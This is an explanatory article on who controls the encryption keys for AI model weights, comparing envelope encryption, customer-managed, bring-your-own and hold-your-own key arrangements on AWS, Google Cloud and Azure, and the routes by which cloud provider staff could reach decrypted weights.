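# Who holds the keys to AI model weights: developers, cloud providers and serving partners

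## What does holding the key to a model's weights mean?

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the comparatively short program that runs them can use the model without asking the company that trained it. Companies that want to keep a model to themselves therefore usually encrypt its stored weights. They can then guard copies of the huge file less closely, as long as they protect the key, a short secret that decrypts it. But the files, and often the key too, tend to sit on machines that belong to someone else.

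Four parties are involved. The developer trained the model and owns its weights. The cloud provider owns and runs the computers that store the weights or run the model. A serving partner is a company other than the developer that offers the model to customers or runs it for its own purposes. It may also be the cloud provider. The end customer sends the model questions and receives answers without needing the weights.

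In the two basic arrangements, a developer either rents computers and runs its own service on them or has a partner serve its model. In their joint design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguish these arrangements by what the provider sells. An infrastructure provider supplies virtual machines, AI chips, storage and key management, and the developer builds its service on top. A provider of "inference-as-a-service" (inference means running a trained model) sells access to the running model, as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services do. The name on a service does not determine who can decrypt the model's weights. The chip maker NVIDIA describes a variant in which an enterprise wants to run the model on its own premises to keep its data there. That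 enterprise is also a serving partner, with itself as the customer.

### Envelope encryption

The usual way to encrypt large files in a cloud uses two keys, and goes by the name of envelope encryption. The data key encrypts the files. The wrapping key encrypts the data key. (Engineers also write DEK and KEK, for data encryption key and key encryption key.) A key management service, or KMS, stores the wrapping key and uses it on request under an access policy, without handing it out. Call the weights W, the data key d and the wrapping key k. Storing the model then takes four steps:

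1. The developer's software obtains a new random data key d.
2. It encrypts the weights with that key: C = Encrypt(d, W).
3. The KMS encrypts the data key with the wrapping key: E = Encrypt(k, d).
4. The software stores C and E and erases its readable copy of d.

To load the model, a machine fetches C and E and sends E to the KMS. The KMS checks its access policy and, if the policy permits the request, decrypts E and returns d. The machine then uses d to decrypt C and recover W. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells users of its KMS that they can safely store a wrapped key such as E next to the encrypted data.

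The wrapping key can itself be encrypted under another key, and that key under another, but AWS points out that the chain has to end in an unencrypted key. Hardware security modules (HSMs) exist to hold that last key. They are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and use them to encrypt and decrypt data internally. AWS states that the keys in its KMS never leave its HSMs unencrypted, so anyone who wants to use one has to call the service.

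Using a second key saves a great deal of work, because a developer that wants to replace its wrapping key re-encrypts only the data key and leaves the weight files as they are. The developer can also give a second party access to the same files, because AWS's encryption software lets users wrap one data key under several wrapping keys. If two companies each control a wrapping key for the same data key, each can open the files alone, and neither can shut the other out by destroying its own key.

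Control of a model's encrypted weights depends on who can decrypt the data key that protects them. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. This size is realistic, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest current models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A 256-bit data key is 32 bytes long, or 64 hexadecimal characters, so the weights file is about 62 billion times larger than the key. A thief could copy the 2 TB in under half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second line, but without the data key would face 2^256 possible keys, a number with 78 digits.

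For this reason Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that encrypted weights may be stored in ordinary cloud storage, with less security than the place where a machine decrypts them. They still see a risk in the theft of encrypted files, because a thief can keep the files for years and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the cipher.

A real system can use more than one data key. A cipher can safely encrypt only so much data with one key, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights are large enough to reach that limit. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that gives every tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix) its own data key. A single master key, in effect the wrapping key, encrypts all the data keys, and the encrypted keys are stored in the file's header with a signed access policy. A remote key server applies that policy before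 it releases anything. The format lets an owner put the encrypted file on a public download site. A model with a thousand tensors would have a thousand data keys but still one wrapping key, so the question of who holds the wrapping key remains. Zhu and colleagues assume a trustworthy key server and leave its protection out of scope, which is reasonable for a file format but leaves custody entirely to whoever runs that server.

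### Five powers over one key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that a key management service (KMS) changes the condition for decrypting the weights from "knowing the key" to "having authorization in the KMS API policy". Custody then covers at least five powers, which different companies can hold: storing the wrapping key, using it, setting the policy for its use, withdrawing it, and seeing the log of its use.

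Suppose a developer creates a wrapping key in a cloud provider's KMS, under the developer's own account. A software company is licensed to offer the model to hospitals and runs it on machines rented from the same provider. The developer writes a policy that lets those machines unwrap the data key. The powers might then be divided as follows.

| Power over the wrapping key | Who holds it in this example |
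|---|---|
| Storing it | The cloud provider, in its HSMs |
| Using it | The software company's machines, by request to the KMS |
| Setting the policy | The developer |
| Withdrawing it | The developer, by changing the policy; the cloud provider, by shutting the service down |
| Seeing the log | The developer, and the cloud provider as operator of the service |

Each of the three companies holds the key to this model in some sense, while the hospitals hold none of the powers. The statement "the developer controls its keys" would be true here, but it would omit that the key is stored in another company's hardware and that a third company's machines can have the weights decrypted whenever they start up.

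The power to set a key's policy deserves the most attention because it includes the power to use the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them, adds himself to the key's policy, and asks the KMS to decrypt the weights. He can do this without ever seeing the wrapping key. Their general rule is that anyone who may edit the policy can, technically, decrypt the model. A list of who may use a key is therefore incomplete unless it includes everyone who may edit the key's policy.

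An HSM prevents people from taking the wrapping key, but a company that runs the whole service might still be able to use the key inside the HSM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count this among the risks of using a cloud provider's own KMS, since the provider could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights. AWS says that keys never leave the HSM unencrypted, but that does not remove this risk, because an attacker needs only the unwrapped data key. A developer can instead run a KMS on its own machine. It then has to build a secure key service, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a challenging engineering task, and protect the connection between that service and the machines that run the model. Cloud customers also have intermediate options, such as bring your own key (the customer generates the key and the provider's KMS holds a copy) and hold your own key (the wrapping key stays outside the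 provider).

When a machine's request succeeds, it receives the data key itself, which opens every copy of the files encrypted with it. If the developer withdraws permission the next day, the KMS will refuse the machine's next request, but a data key that the machine has kept will still work. Withdrawing permission is still important for machines that have gone out of service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could revive an old system with a known flaw and use its forgotten permission to decrypt the weights. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline by default and connecting it only when a machine has to load the model.

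The log lets a developer notice a key request that came at the wrong time or from the wrong machine, but it gives the developer no control over the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging for tracking down illicit use, wherever the KMS is located. The log covers only activity at the KMS, so it can show that a machine obtained the data key at nine o'clock but not what the machine did with the weights at ten. That would require a separate record, which may not exist.

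### The copy that runs

All of this protects stored copies. To answer a question, a computer multiplies the numbers in the question by the numbers in the weights, so it needs the weights' actual values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that inference needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. The machine therefore decrypts the weights into its memory and passes them to the AI chips, and a readable copy stays in memory for as long as the service runs. Cohere, another model developer, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* that customers' data is likewise readable in memory during processing, even if it is encrypted on disk and on the network. A developer that keeps its wrapping key in a vault on another continent has protected the files on disk, but the running copy depends on other defences.

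One conceivable way around this is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In principle, a host could use it to run a model whose weights it cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique was not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI inference demands, so they treated full decryption as a requirement.

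Work published in 2026 is much faster, but most of it, including the headline results, encrypts the user's queries rather than the model's weights. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) distinguishes these two set-ups. The choice between them depends on whether the model's owner is willing to show the model to the server. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an open model of eight billion parameters on an encrypted input of 128 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) in 366.4 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 chip. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the time to process 128 private tokens with a model of the same size to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. In both systems the server works with readable weights, and Fan and colleagues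 state explicitly that they do not protect the weights.

Hiding the weights as well is harder because it requires more computation. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), multiplication takes the most computation in these schemes, especially when both values are encrypted. When only the input is encrypted, most of the work is multiplying encrypted numbers by readable weights. If the weights are encrypted too, nearly every multiplication is between two encrypted values. Leaving the user's question readable would help little, because the first layer's output would already be encrypted when it was multiplied by the second layer's weights. The final answer would also be encrypted, so someone with the right key would have to decrypt every reply.

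*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), the broadest review of the field, covers 62 systems that run language models and related models under cryptographic protection, using either homomorphic encryption or protocols that split the computation among several parties. Of these, 49 protect both the input and the model. However, "model privacy" in this literature means hiding the weights from the client who sends the query, whereas a developer worried about its host needs to hide them from the server.

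Even on those easier terms, cryptographic protection does not yet work at the scale of the largest models. Das and colleagues found that the largest model anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record unchanged since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. They project that a 70-billion-parameter model would need about two minutes per token with the fastest family of methods and hours with the slowest, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection. A 405-billion-parameter model would need more than six minutes per token with the fastest methods, excluding set-up, which would involve terabytes of key material. These projections extrapolate from systems with different assumptions (Das and colleagues judged only one of 1,891 pairs to be directly comparable), so only the orders of magnitude are reliable. Still, the gap of three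 to five orders of magnitude is wide enough that the 2025 judgement holds in 2026.

In practice, defending a running copy therefore means protecting the machine it runs on. Providers can restrict operator access, which is their own staff's access to customers' systems. Hardware makers offer trusted execution environments, areas of a computer whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. A KMS can release a data key only to machines that prove they are running approved code in such an area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the protection must extend to the AI chips, which are physically separate from the main processor and receive the weights from it.

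Unless the developer trained the model inside a protected environment, an unencrypted backup may also remain from before the weights were encrypted. Anyone with that backup can read the weights without a key.

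## What changes when the customer brings or holds its own key?

A developer that stores its weights with a cloud provider is that provider's customer, and the large providers offer customers four arrangements for the wrapping key. All four use envelope encryption, but they differ in where the wrapping key is kept and who decides when to use it.

### Four arrangements

With a provider-managed key, the provider makes all the decisions about the key. Its storage service uses the wrapping key whenever someone with permission to read a file requests it. AWS calls such keys AWS managed keys when its KMS creates them on behalf of a storage or database service. Because the developer has no control over the key, the encryption adds no second check beyond the storage permissions, and an intruder who can read the storage bucket gets readable weights. The encryption does protect the weights if someone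 steals the provider's disks.

With a customer-managed key, the developer creates the wrapping key in the provider's KMS and writes its policy. According to AWS's *External key stores*, AWS generates and uses the key in HSMs it owns and is responsible for the key's security and durability, while the customer decides who may use it. An intruder now needs permissions for both the key and the bucket, which is why the intruder Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe had to add himself to the key's policy.

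BYOK changes where the key comes from. The developer generates it in its own HSM and imports a copy into the provider's KMS, which uses the copy like a key it generated itself. The developer can keep the original as a backup and, on AWS, can delete the imported copy on demand or set it to expire. AWS suggests that importing a key with a very short lifetime might give about as much control as keeping the key outside, without the risks to speed and availability. For instance, a developer could import the key just before a planned launch, let its servers load the model, and have the copy expire an hour later. This works only if AWS erases the expired copy, and the developer would have no log of its own to compare with AWS's.

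With HYOK, the wrapping key never enters the provider's systems. It stays in an external key manager, and the provider's KMS stores only a reference to it and has to ask the external system to do the unwrapping. The five powers of custody are then divided like this:

| Power over the wrapping key | Provider-managed | Customer-managed | BYOK | HYOK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing it | Provider | Provider | Provider holds a copy; developer can keep the original | Developer, or a company it hires |
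| Using it | Provider's storage service, for anyone allowed to read the file | Whoever the key policy names, through the KMS | As for a customer-managed key | External key manager, when the provider's KMS asks |
| Setting the policy | Provider | Developer | Developer | Developer, in the KMS and again outside it |
| Withdrawing it | Provider | Developer or provider | Developer or provider | Developer or provider |
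| Seeing the log | Provider, which may show the customer part of it | Developer and provider | Developer and provider | Developer and provider, each with a separate log |

The provider appears in every column under withdrawal because it runs the storage service and can stop serving the files. Some products fall between the columns. For example, AWS lets a customer back AWS KMS with a cluster of HSMs that the customer manages but that runs inside AWS.

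### One read through AWS's external key store

AWS calls its HYOK feature External Key Store, or XKS. The developer has to supply both the external key manager and a proxy, which is software that translates requests from AWS KMS into a form the key manager accepts. AWS KMS communicates with the key manager only through this proxy.

Two keys now do the work of the single wrapping key. AWS KMS keeps key material of its own, which we can call a, and the developer's key manager holds the external key x. When the storage service writes a file, AWS KMS generates the data key d and encrypts it with a. The external key manager then encrypts the result with x. The wrapped data key stored beside the file is therefore E = Encrypt(x, Encrypt(a, d)). AWS calls this double encryption. Reading one encrypted weight file reverses it:

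1. A server asks S3, Amazon's storage service, for the file. S3 sends the wrapped data key E to AWS KMS and requests decryption.
2. AWS KMS checks its own key policy. It then sends E and the identifier of the external key to the developer's proxy, in a signed request that also names the AWS identity behind the call.
3. The proxy verifies the signature, applies any further rules the developer has written, and passes the request to the external key manager.
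4. The external key manager removes the outer layer with x and returns Encrypt(a, d) through the proxy.
5. AWS KMS removes the inner layer with a, inside its own HSMs, and gives the readable data key d to S3.
6. S3 decrypts the file with d and sends the readable weights to the server.

AWS's guide describes reading a file in less detail than writing one, so the order of steps 4 and 5 is inferred from the order in which the encryption layers were added. The guide does state that the readable data key never goes to the proxy. AWS holds that key, first in KMS and then in S3. The developer holds the external key but never sees the data key.

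Because the two layers are nested, AWS cannot unwrap the data key without the external key, and the developer cannot use the external key to unwrap it outside AWS. If someone deletes the KMS key on the AWS side, a new one linked to the same external key will not decrypt the old files. HYOK on AWS lets the developer block decryption but not decrypt independently, so a developer that wants to be able to leave AWS needs another copy of its weights.

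AWS documents tight limits for external key stores (XKS). The external key must be a 256-bit symmetric AES key, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts. AWS advises customers to choose a region where the network round trip to the key manager takes at most 35 milliseconds. According to AWS's *Monitor external key stores*, the proxy has 250 milliseconds to answer each request, and AWS KMS retries once after a network timeout. The guide recommends a key manager that can handle 1,800 requests a second and warns that requests may be refused as traffic nears that rate, measured as 540,000 calls in five minutes. Thales, which makes key managers, reports in its *AWS XKS Performance Summary* how many encryptions its product completes before response times exceed the 250-millisecond limit.

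In its launch announcement, AWS expected only a small percentage of customers to turn the feature on and advised doing so only where a regulation requires keys outside its data centres. One of the product managers who worked on it said, "you are running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path." Some customers without such a requirement had asked for external keys, but according to AWS they all settled for keys in its cloud after comparing the drawbacks. AWS has an interest in this advice because it runs the alternative, but the drawbacks it names are real. The customer has to buy and run HSMs, and if they fail or respond too slowly, its cloud services cannot decrypt data.

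An engineer who publishes as jeremylem connected S3 to a key on his own Mac, using a software substitute for an HSM and the sample proxy that AWS publishes. He uploaded a short text file and downloaded it again to confirm that the decryption passed through his machine. He also found a bug in optimised builds of the proxy, which reported his AES key as an RSA key of length zero, so AWS KMS refused it. The bug only blocked access, but a developer that runs such a proxy has to maintain software that handles every request for its wrapping key.

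### How many calls does it take to load a model?

If the 2 TB model is stored as 400 files of 5 GB, each with its own data key, 1,000 servers that each read the whole model will download 400,000 files. AWS's *Request quotas* states that S3 makes one decryption request to the KMS for each download of a file encrypted this way. The same page gives a default limit of 1,800 requests a second for each external key store. Ordinary symmetric keys in AWS KMS have limits of 10,000 to 100,000 a second, depending on the region.

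| Set-up | Unwrap calls | Time at 1,800 a second | Time at 10,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 data keys, whole files | 400,000 | 222 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 400 data keys, each file fetched in 50 parts with one call per part | 20 million | about 3 hours | 33 minutes |
| One data key for all files, unwrapped once per server | 1,000 | under 1 second | 0.1 seconds |

The 222 seconds of key calls matter only on a fast network. A server with a connection of ten gigabits a second needs about 27 minutes to download 2 TB, so the key calls would hardly slow it down. At 100 gigabits a second the download takes 160 seconds, and the key calls become the bottleneck. If software fetches large files in pieces and every piece triggers a call, as in the middle row, a start that should take minutes takes hours. A developer should not count on getting a higher limit, because the AWS page lists the 1,800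 as adjustable in one place and as fixed in another.

One way to make fewer calls is to turn on S3's bucket keys option, which lets S3 keep key material for a few minutes instead of requesting it each time. Alternatively, a developer that encrypts the files with its own software can use one data key for all 400, so each server needs only one unwrap call.

If all 400 files share one key, anyone who obtains it can decrypt the whole 2 TB model. With separate keys, one leak exposes only 5 GB, a quarter of one percent of the model, which is of little use alone. Sharing the key also means that a server that should read only one file could decrypt the other 399, and the log would contain one entry per server instead of showing each file. To replace the key after a leak, the developer would have to re-encrypt all 2 TB. It would also have to stay within the limit on how much data a cipher can safely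 encrypt with one key. The loss of separation matters less for servers that load the complete model, since they would need all 400 separate keys anyway.

A third layer of keys avoids some of these drawbacks. The developer keeps 400 data keys, wraps them with one intermediate key, and has the KMS unwrap only that one. Zhu and colleagues' file format uses its master key this way, and Microsoft recommends a similar hierarchy to customers who encrypt large amounts of data. Each server again needs only one call to the KMS, and the developer can replace a single file's key by re-encrypting 5 GB, but anyone who obtains the intermediate key can still decrypt every file.

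### Google's version

Google's Cloud External Key Manager, or Cloud EKM, resembles XKS in its main features. For symmetric keys, Google's KMS applies an inner layer of encryption with its own key material, the customer's key manager applies the outer layer, and decryption requires both. Google Cloud says that it never stores or caches the external key and that it contacts the key manager for each request. Requests can include a reason code, and the key manager can refuse a request based on that code. The connection runs over the internet or a private network, and Google advises customers to keep keys geographically close to the Google location that uses them.

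A developer can build an XKS proxy from AWS's published specification. For Cloud EKM, Google Cloud directs customers to a list of supported key managers, and jeremylem found no public specification for building one. Google also offers coordinated keys, which let the customer use Google's KMS to create, rotate or destroy keys in the external key manager. Google needs the customer's permission for this and cannot alter the permissions in the external system. However, someone who controls the customer's Google account could then start a key's destruction without logging in to the key manager.

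With a partner-managed EKM, another company runs the key manager and creates the keys for the developer. The key still counts as external because Google does not have it, but the developer does not hold it either, so "hold your own key" is a misleading name. The same is true of any key manager that a developer rents as a service.

Developers would normally keep weights in Cloud Storage, on the disks of Compute Engine machines, or in the file systems Filestore and Managed Lustre, and Cloud EKM covers all of these. Google Cloud also lists Vertex AI, its platform for building and serving models, but that support applies to data a customer stores in the service. It doesn't show whose key protects the weights of models that other developers offer through Vertex AI. AWS instead has a general rule that a service that accepts customer-managed symmetric keys also accepts external ones. At launch,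 AWS counted more than 100 such services, including S3 and the virtual disks of its rented machines.

### Microsoft's two options

Microsoft long argued that customers could get the benefits of an external key without moving it out of the cloud. Its Managed HSM service offers a stricter form of customer-managed key. Each customer gets its own isolated partitions of HSM hardware in Microsoft's data centres, and the software that handles requests to them runs in a trusted execution environment that is meant to be unreadable to Microsoft's operators.

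The customer also receives a file called the security domain, without which no one can restore the HSM or its backups. Keys that the customer keeps offline protect the file. A set-up guide by the key-management company Fortanix (2026) uses three keys, any two of which can unlock it. Microsoft can therefore store the backups without being able to open them.

The design protects the wrapping key against theft more thoroughly than against misuse. Microsoft acknowledges that anyone allowed to call the unwrap function can still expose the data key. It also warns that the top administrators of the customer's own Microsoft directory can take control of a Managed HSM in an emergency and change its access list. If a developer uses Managed HSM, those administrators are therefore among the people who can have its weights decrypted.

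Some customers are required by law or contract to keep the key outside the provider's buildings. Microsoft announced external key management for Managed HSM for these customers in June 2025 (*Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*). A public preview opened in July 2026, with access on request. The feature was generally available by 20 October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Expands Sovereign Cloud Capabilities, Adds EU Data Oversight* (2026), which drew on Microsoft's announcement in Paris. Older comparisons, including jeremylem's, are out of date where they describe Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as having no such option.

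Azure Managed HSM forwards each request through a proxy to the customer's own HSM. The customer can build the proxy from a published specification, as on AWS. *Azure Managed HSM External Key Management*, from the Swiss HSM maker Securosys, gives the same 250-millisecond limit as AWS.

The keys are a different kind, though. Fortanix tells users to create an RSA key, which has separate public and private halves, and register it in Azure for wrapping and unwrapping. Microsoft wrote, in a general description of external key stores that predates the preview, that the proxy returns the data key unencrypted, protected only by the encrypted connection. If the released product works like that, the developer's systems handle readable data keys, and the developer could unwrap them without Microsoft's help. Someone who broke into the proxy could read them too, whereas an intruder at an AWS customer's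 proxy would find them still wrapped in AWS's inner layer.

The sources differ on which Azure services accept an external key. In September 2026, during the preview, Fortanix described the feature as starting with Azure Blob Storage, which stores large files. Securosys states that it works with every Azure service that supports customer-managed keys. Microsoft limits it to services that accept customer-managed keys held in Managed HSM. Microsoft's list of services shows that Azure Kubernetes Service, which many companies use to run groups of servers, qualifies. Blob Storage is the best-documented place to keep weight files under an external key. A developer should check any AI service against Microsoft's list before relying on that service.

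Like AWS, Microsoft discourages most customers from using the feature. Its *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* recommends it only where a rule demands it and says its purpose is meeting regulatory constraints, "not increasing baseline security." Part of this argument is sound, because the proxy must stay online with credentials for the HSM. The HSM must also respond within a quarter of a second, which leaves no time for two employees to insert smart cards.

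This objection is weaker for model weights than for a busy database, because servers need the key mainly when they start. A developer could keep its proxy switched off and have two employees approve switching it on for each launch. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly suggest keeping a KMS offline for particularly risky models. This routine would not suit weights whose servers restart at unpredictable times.

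The term "external" also does little to specify how far the key manager is from the provider's cloud. AWS allows the key manager to run in any cloud other than its own, and Securosys lets customers run its Azure proxy inside Azure. *Las compañías podrán mantener el control total de sus claves de cifrado* (2026), a release carried by Periodista Digital, describes a mixed design by Eviden, the product brand of the French company Atos. The key management software runs on a protected virtual machine in Azure to save time, while an HSM outside Azure serves as root of trust and backup. The developer then relies on the virtual machine's hardware protection to keep Microsoft away from keys in use, a reliance that a fully external key manager would avoid.

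### What the provider still receives

Under HYOK, AWS, Google and Microsoft never receive the external wrapping key, so vendors' claim that customers keep sole control of encryption keys is accurate for that key. The providers may still be able to obtain the weights. When S3 reads a file in step 6 above, it has the readable data key and then the readable weights. It also had both when the developer uploaded the file, because with this form of encryption the developer sends readable weights and S3 encrypts them on arrival.

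A dishonest provider could therefore read the files without attacking the external key manager. It could keep a copy of the data key from a legitimate request and use it to open any file encrypted with that key, even after the developer shut down its proxy. New data keys would protect newly encrypted files from the old copy, but would not help against a provider that had kept the weights. jeremylem reaches the same conclusion and adds that a government could compel a provider to hand over any keys it had kept. AWS states that its services destroy the readable data key after encrypting a file, though some cache it for a time. There is no sign that they do otherwise, but an external key does not force them to destroy it.

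HYOK does limit later access to the weights. If the developer refuses all further key requests, a provider that behaved honestly until then has only encrypted files it cannot open, even if someone else takes control of it. However, a service may keep using a data key that is still in its cache. The protection is therefore strongest for files that nobody has read for a while, such as an old model kept as a backup, and weakest for a model that servers load every hour.

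The developer also gains a second point at which it can refuse a request. An intruder who has taken over its AWS administrator account can still add himself to the key's policy, but his request then has to pass the proxy, whose rules he cannot edit from AWS. A proxy that accepts only the model servers' identities would refuse him unless he also took over one of those identities. The proxy still relies on AWS to identify the caller. Microsoft makes the general point that an external system may be able to confirm only that a request came from the provider's KMS, not who is behind it. A compromised KMS could then send improper requests that look valid.

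Every use of the external key passes through the developer's systems and appears in the independent log, so the provider cannot hide one by leaving it out of its own records. In the loading example, 1,000 servers should cause 400,000 requests, so a log with 400,400 would warrant investigation. But the log cannot show reads that used a cached data key, or anything the provider did with a data key after receiving it.

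Managed HSM and an external HSM both give the decrypted data key to the Azure service that requested it. Moving the HSM out of Microsoft's facilities changes who could misuse the wrapping key, but Azure otherwise handles the data key the same way.

### Encrypting before upload

A developer that does not want the storage service to have access to its weights can encrypt them on its own machines and upload only the encrypted files. This is client-side encryption, as opposed to the server-side encryption that S3 performs. S3 cannot read the files and returns them still encrypted. The server that runs the model fetches them, obtains the data key separately, and decrypts them.

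A developer that encrypts its weights before upload loses less functionality than most cloud customers would. When a company encrypts its database this way, the provider can no longer search or sort the records for it. Weight files don't need that processing, since the storage service only has to keep them and return them.

Which AWS services handle the data key depends on where it comes from. AWS's encryption software can request it from AWS KMS, even with an external key store. S3 then never handles the data key, but AWS KMS still generates it and unwraps it on each request, so the key still passes through AWS. To avoid this, the developer has to generate the data key itself and wrap it in a key service outside AWS. The 1,800-call limit would no longer apply, but the developer would have to run its own KMS.

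| Arrangement on AWS | Does S3 receive readable weights? | Does AWS KMS receive the readable data key? |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side encryption, customer-managed key or BYOK | Yes | Yes |
| Server-side encryption, HYOK | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption before upload, data key from AWS KMS (with or without HYOK) | No | Yes |
| Encryption before upload, data key from the developer's own service | No | No |

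For pure storage, such as a backup that the developer will only ever load on its own hardware, the arrangement in the last row keeps the provider out as long as the cipher holds. jeremylem recommends either this arrangement or avoiding the cloud to anyone who considers the cloud provider a threat. But most developers rent computers as well as storage. The files are then decrypted on a server in the provider's data centre, which holds the data key and the weights in its memory, so the developer's protection depends on whether the provider's staff can get into that server.

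## Can a cloud provider's staff reach the weights or their keys?

A single employee of a large cloud provider would probably struggle to copy a developer's model weights from a rented server. AWS builds its servers without a way for staff to log in, and an outside review found no gaps in that design. Google and Microsoft let customers refuse many staff requests for access. But each provider writes the software that enforces these limits, so the company as a whole could get around them even if no single employee could.

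### Five routes to the weights

| Route | What staff could get | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in to the host machine | Readable weights and data keys from memory | Building the host without a login; requiring the customer's approval only narrows the route |
| Reading stored files or disks | Encrypted files | Encryption, if the reader cannot also use the key |
| Changing a key's policy, or taking over the customer's administrator account | Permission to decrypt | A second policy in an external key manager |
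| Installing altered software | Whatever that software handles, including weights in memory | Signed software, review by several people, and attestation (a signed statement from hardware about which code is running) |
| Handling the hardware | Disks, and possibly the contents of memory | Guarded buildings, and encryption of disks and memory |

The host is the physical machine, which often runs several customers' virtual machines side by side. A program called the hypervisor keeps them apart.

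An insider may need to obtain both the encrypted files and the key, because the files are useless without it. But a modified hypervisor could copy weights that the developer's server had already decrypted, because it manages the memory of every virtual machine. The copying would not require an extra request to the KMS.

### Access with the customer's permission

Under Google's Access Approval, a Google employee who needs to see a customer's content, for example to resolve a support ticket, has to wait for the customer to approve a request. A companion service, Access Transparency, gives the customer a log of what staff did and why. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox is a similar approval process for Azure. An engineer asks for temporary access, Microsoft reviews the request internally, and the customer then approves or rejects it. If the customer doesn't respond within four days, the request expires.

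According to Microsoft's documentation, engineers do not need Lockbox approval in emergencies such as a major outage, or when they come across customer data by accident while repairing the platform. Legal demands for data do not trigger a Lockbox request either. Microsoft staff may therefore have seen a developer's data even if the developer has rejected every request.

Supervision also depends on the supervisor's skill. In *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (2025), ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain US military cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but often could not tell whether a command was harmful. ProPublica did not establish that anyone had abused the arrangement, and Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within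 days of the report. A developer that approves a support session has a similar problem if it does not understand what the engineer is about to do.

Criminals can also bribe people who have legitimate access. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid overseas support agents to copy customer records, affecting about 69,000 people. The agents' jobs required them to see such records. Coinbase is not a cloud provider, but the method would work against any company whose support staff can open customers' data.

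Google's Key Access Justifications apply the idea of permission to the key. A customer can use the feature with keys in Google's own KMS, where Google enforces the customer's rules. With an external key manager, the customer's system can enforce them:

1. A Google service needs a data key to read a file. The developer's server may have asked for the file, or a Google employee or internal process may have done so.
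2. Google's systems attach a code that gives the reason.
3. Google's KMS sends the wrapped data key and the code to the external key manager.
4. The key manager compares the code with the developer's policy, and either removes its layer of encryption or refuses.

Separate codes cover the customer's own use of its data, support that the customer asked for, work that Google started, and legal demands. Another code covers requests that seem to come from the customer but are made within seven days after Google reset the customer's top administrator account. A developer that refuses requests with this code gains some protection against a Google employee who takes over its account to change a key's policy.

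However, Google supplies the code, so the key manager can confirm that a request came from Google but not that the stated reason is true. If someone altered Google's software to label a staff member's read as the customer's own, a key manager that accepts customer reads would approve it. The developer might still notice the false label in its own log if the request came when none of its servers were starting.

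Key Access Justifications are therefore most useful against honest staff who follow procedure and against insiders who cannot change the software that assigns the justification codes.

### Servers without a login

AWS relies less on permission for its rented servers, called EC2 instances. They run on the Nitro System, a combination of custom hardware and software. Separate cards control the machine and handle its network and storage traffic, a security chip protects the firmware, and a small hypervisor divides up the processor and memory. AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read an instance's memory. Staff doing maintenance must use a limited set of administrative commands. AWS logs each use, and none of the commands gives access to customer data.

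Because of this design, AWS engineers cannot examine the machine where a rare fault occurred and have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate test hardware. A company with a hidden emergency login would not need to do this, so the inconvenience is modest evidence for AWS's claim, although the report of it also comes from AWS.

AWS hired the British security consultancy NCC Group in late 2022 to review the design of its Nitro System. The French edition of the resulting report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), examines seven claims. Four concern access to data: staff cannot log in to hosts, administrative commands cannot reach customer content, and staff can read neither encrypted disks nor encrypted network traffic. Two others are that every administrative command requires authorisation and is logged. The seventh is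 that hosts run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly. The reviewers concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims.

They also explained how the design limits what a dishonest operator can do. Each command needs a digital token that expires quickly and works only on particular machines, and quotas cap how many machines one person can affect. The design has no emergency procedure for switching off the protections. It also rules out special software versions for individual instances, so an insider who wanted one developer's weights would have to get a change through the normal review and release process, where more colleagues could notice it. Redford and Kuan compared the likely harm from a malicious operator to that of a small hardware failure.

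The review is good evidence that AWS did not design a staff login into Nitro, but weaker evidence about the machines now in service. Redford and Kuan relied on interviews with Nitro engineers and on AWS's documents, and did no hands-on testing. The review excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and the physical security of the buildings. The reviewers could not confirm that AWS had built the system as designed, and they gave no assurance about later changes, whether voluntary or forced on AWS. Part of their case against malicious software updates rests on the incentives of the people who approve updates.

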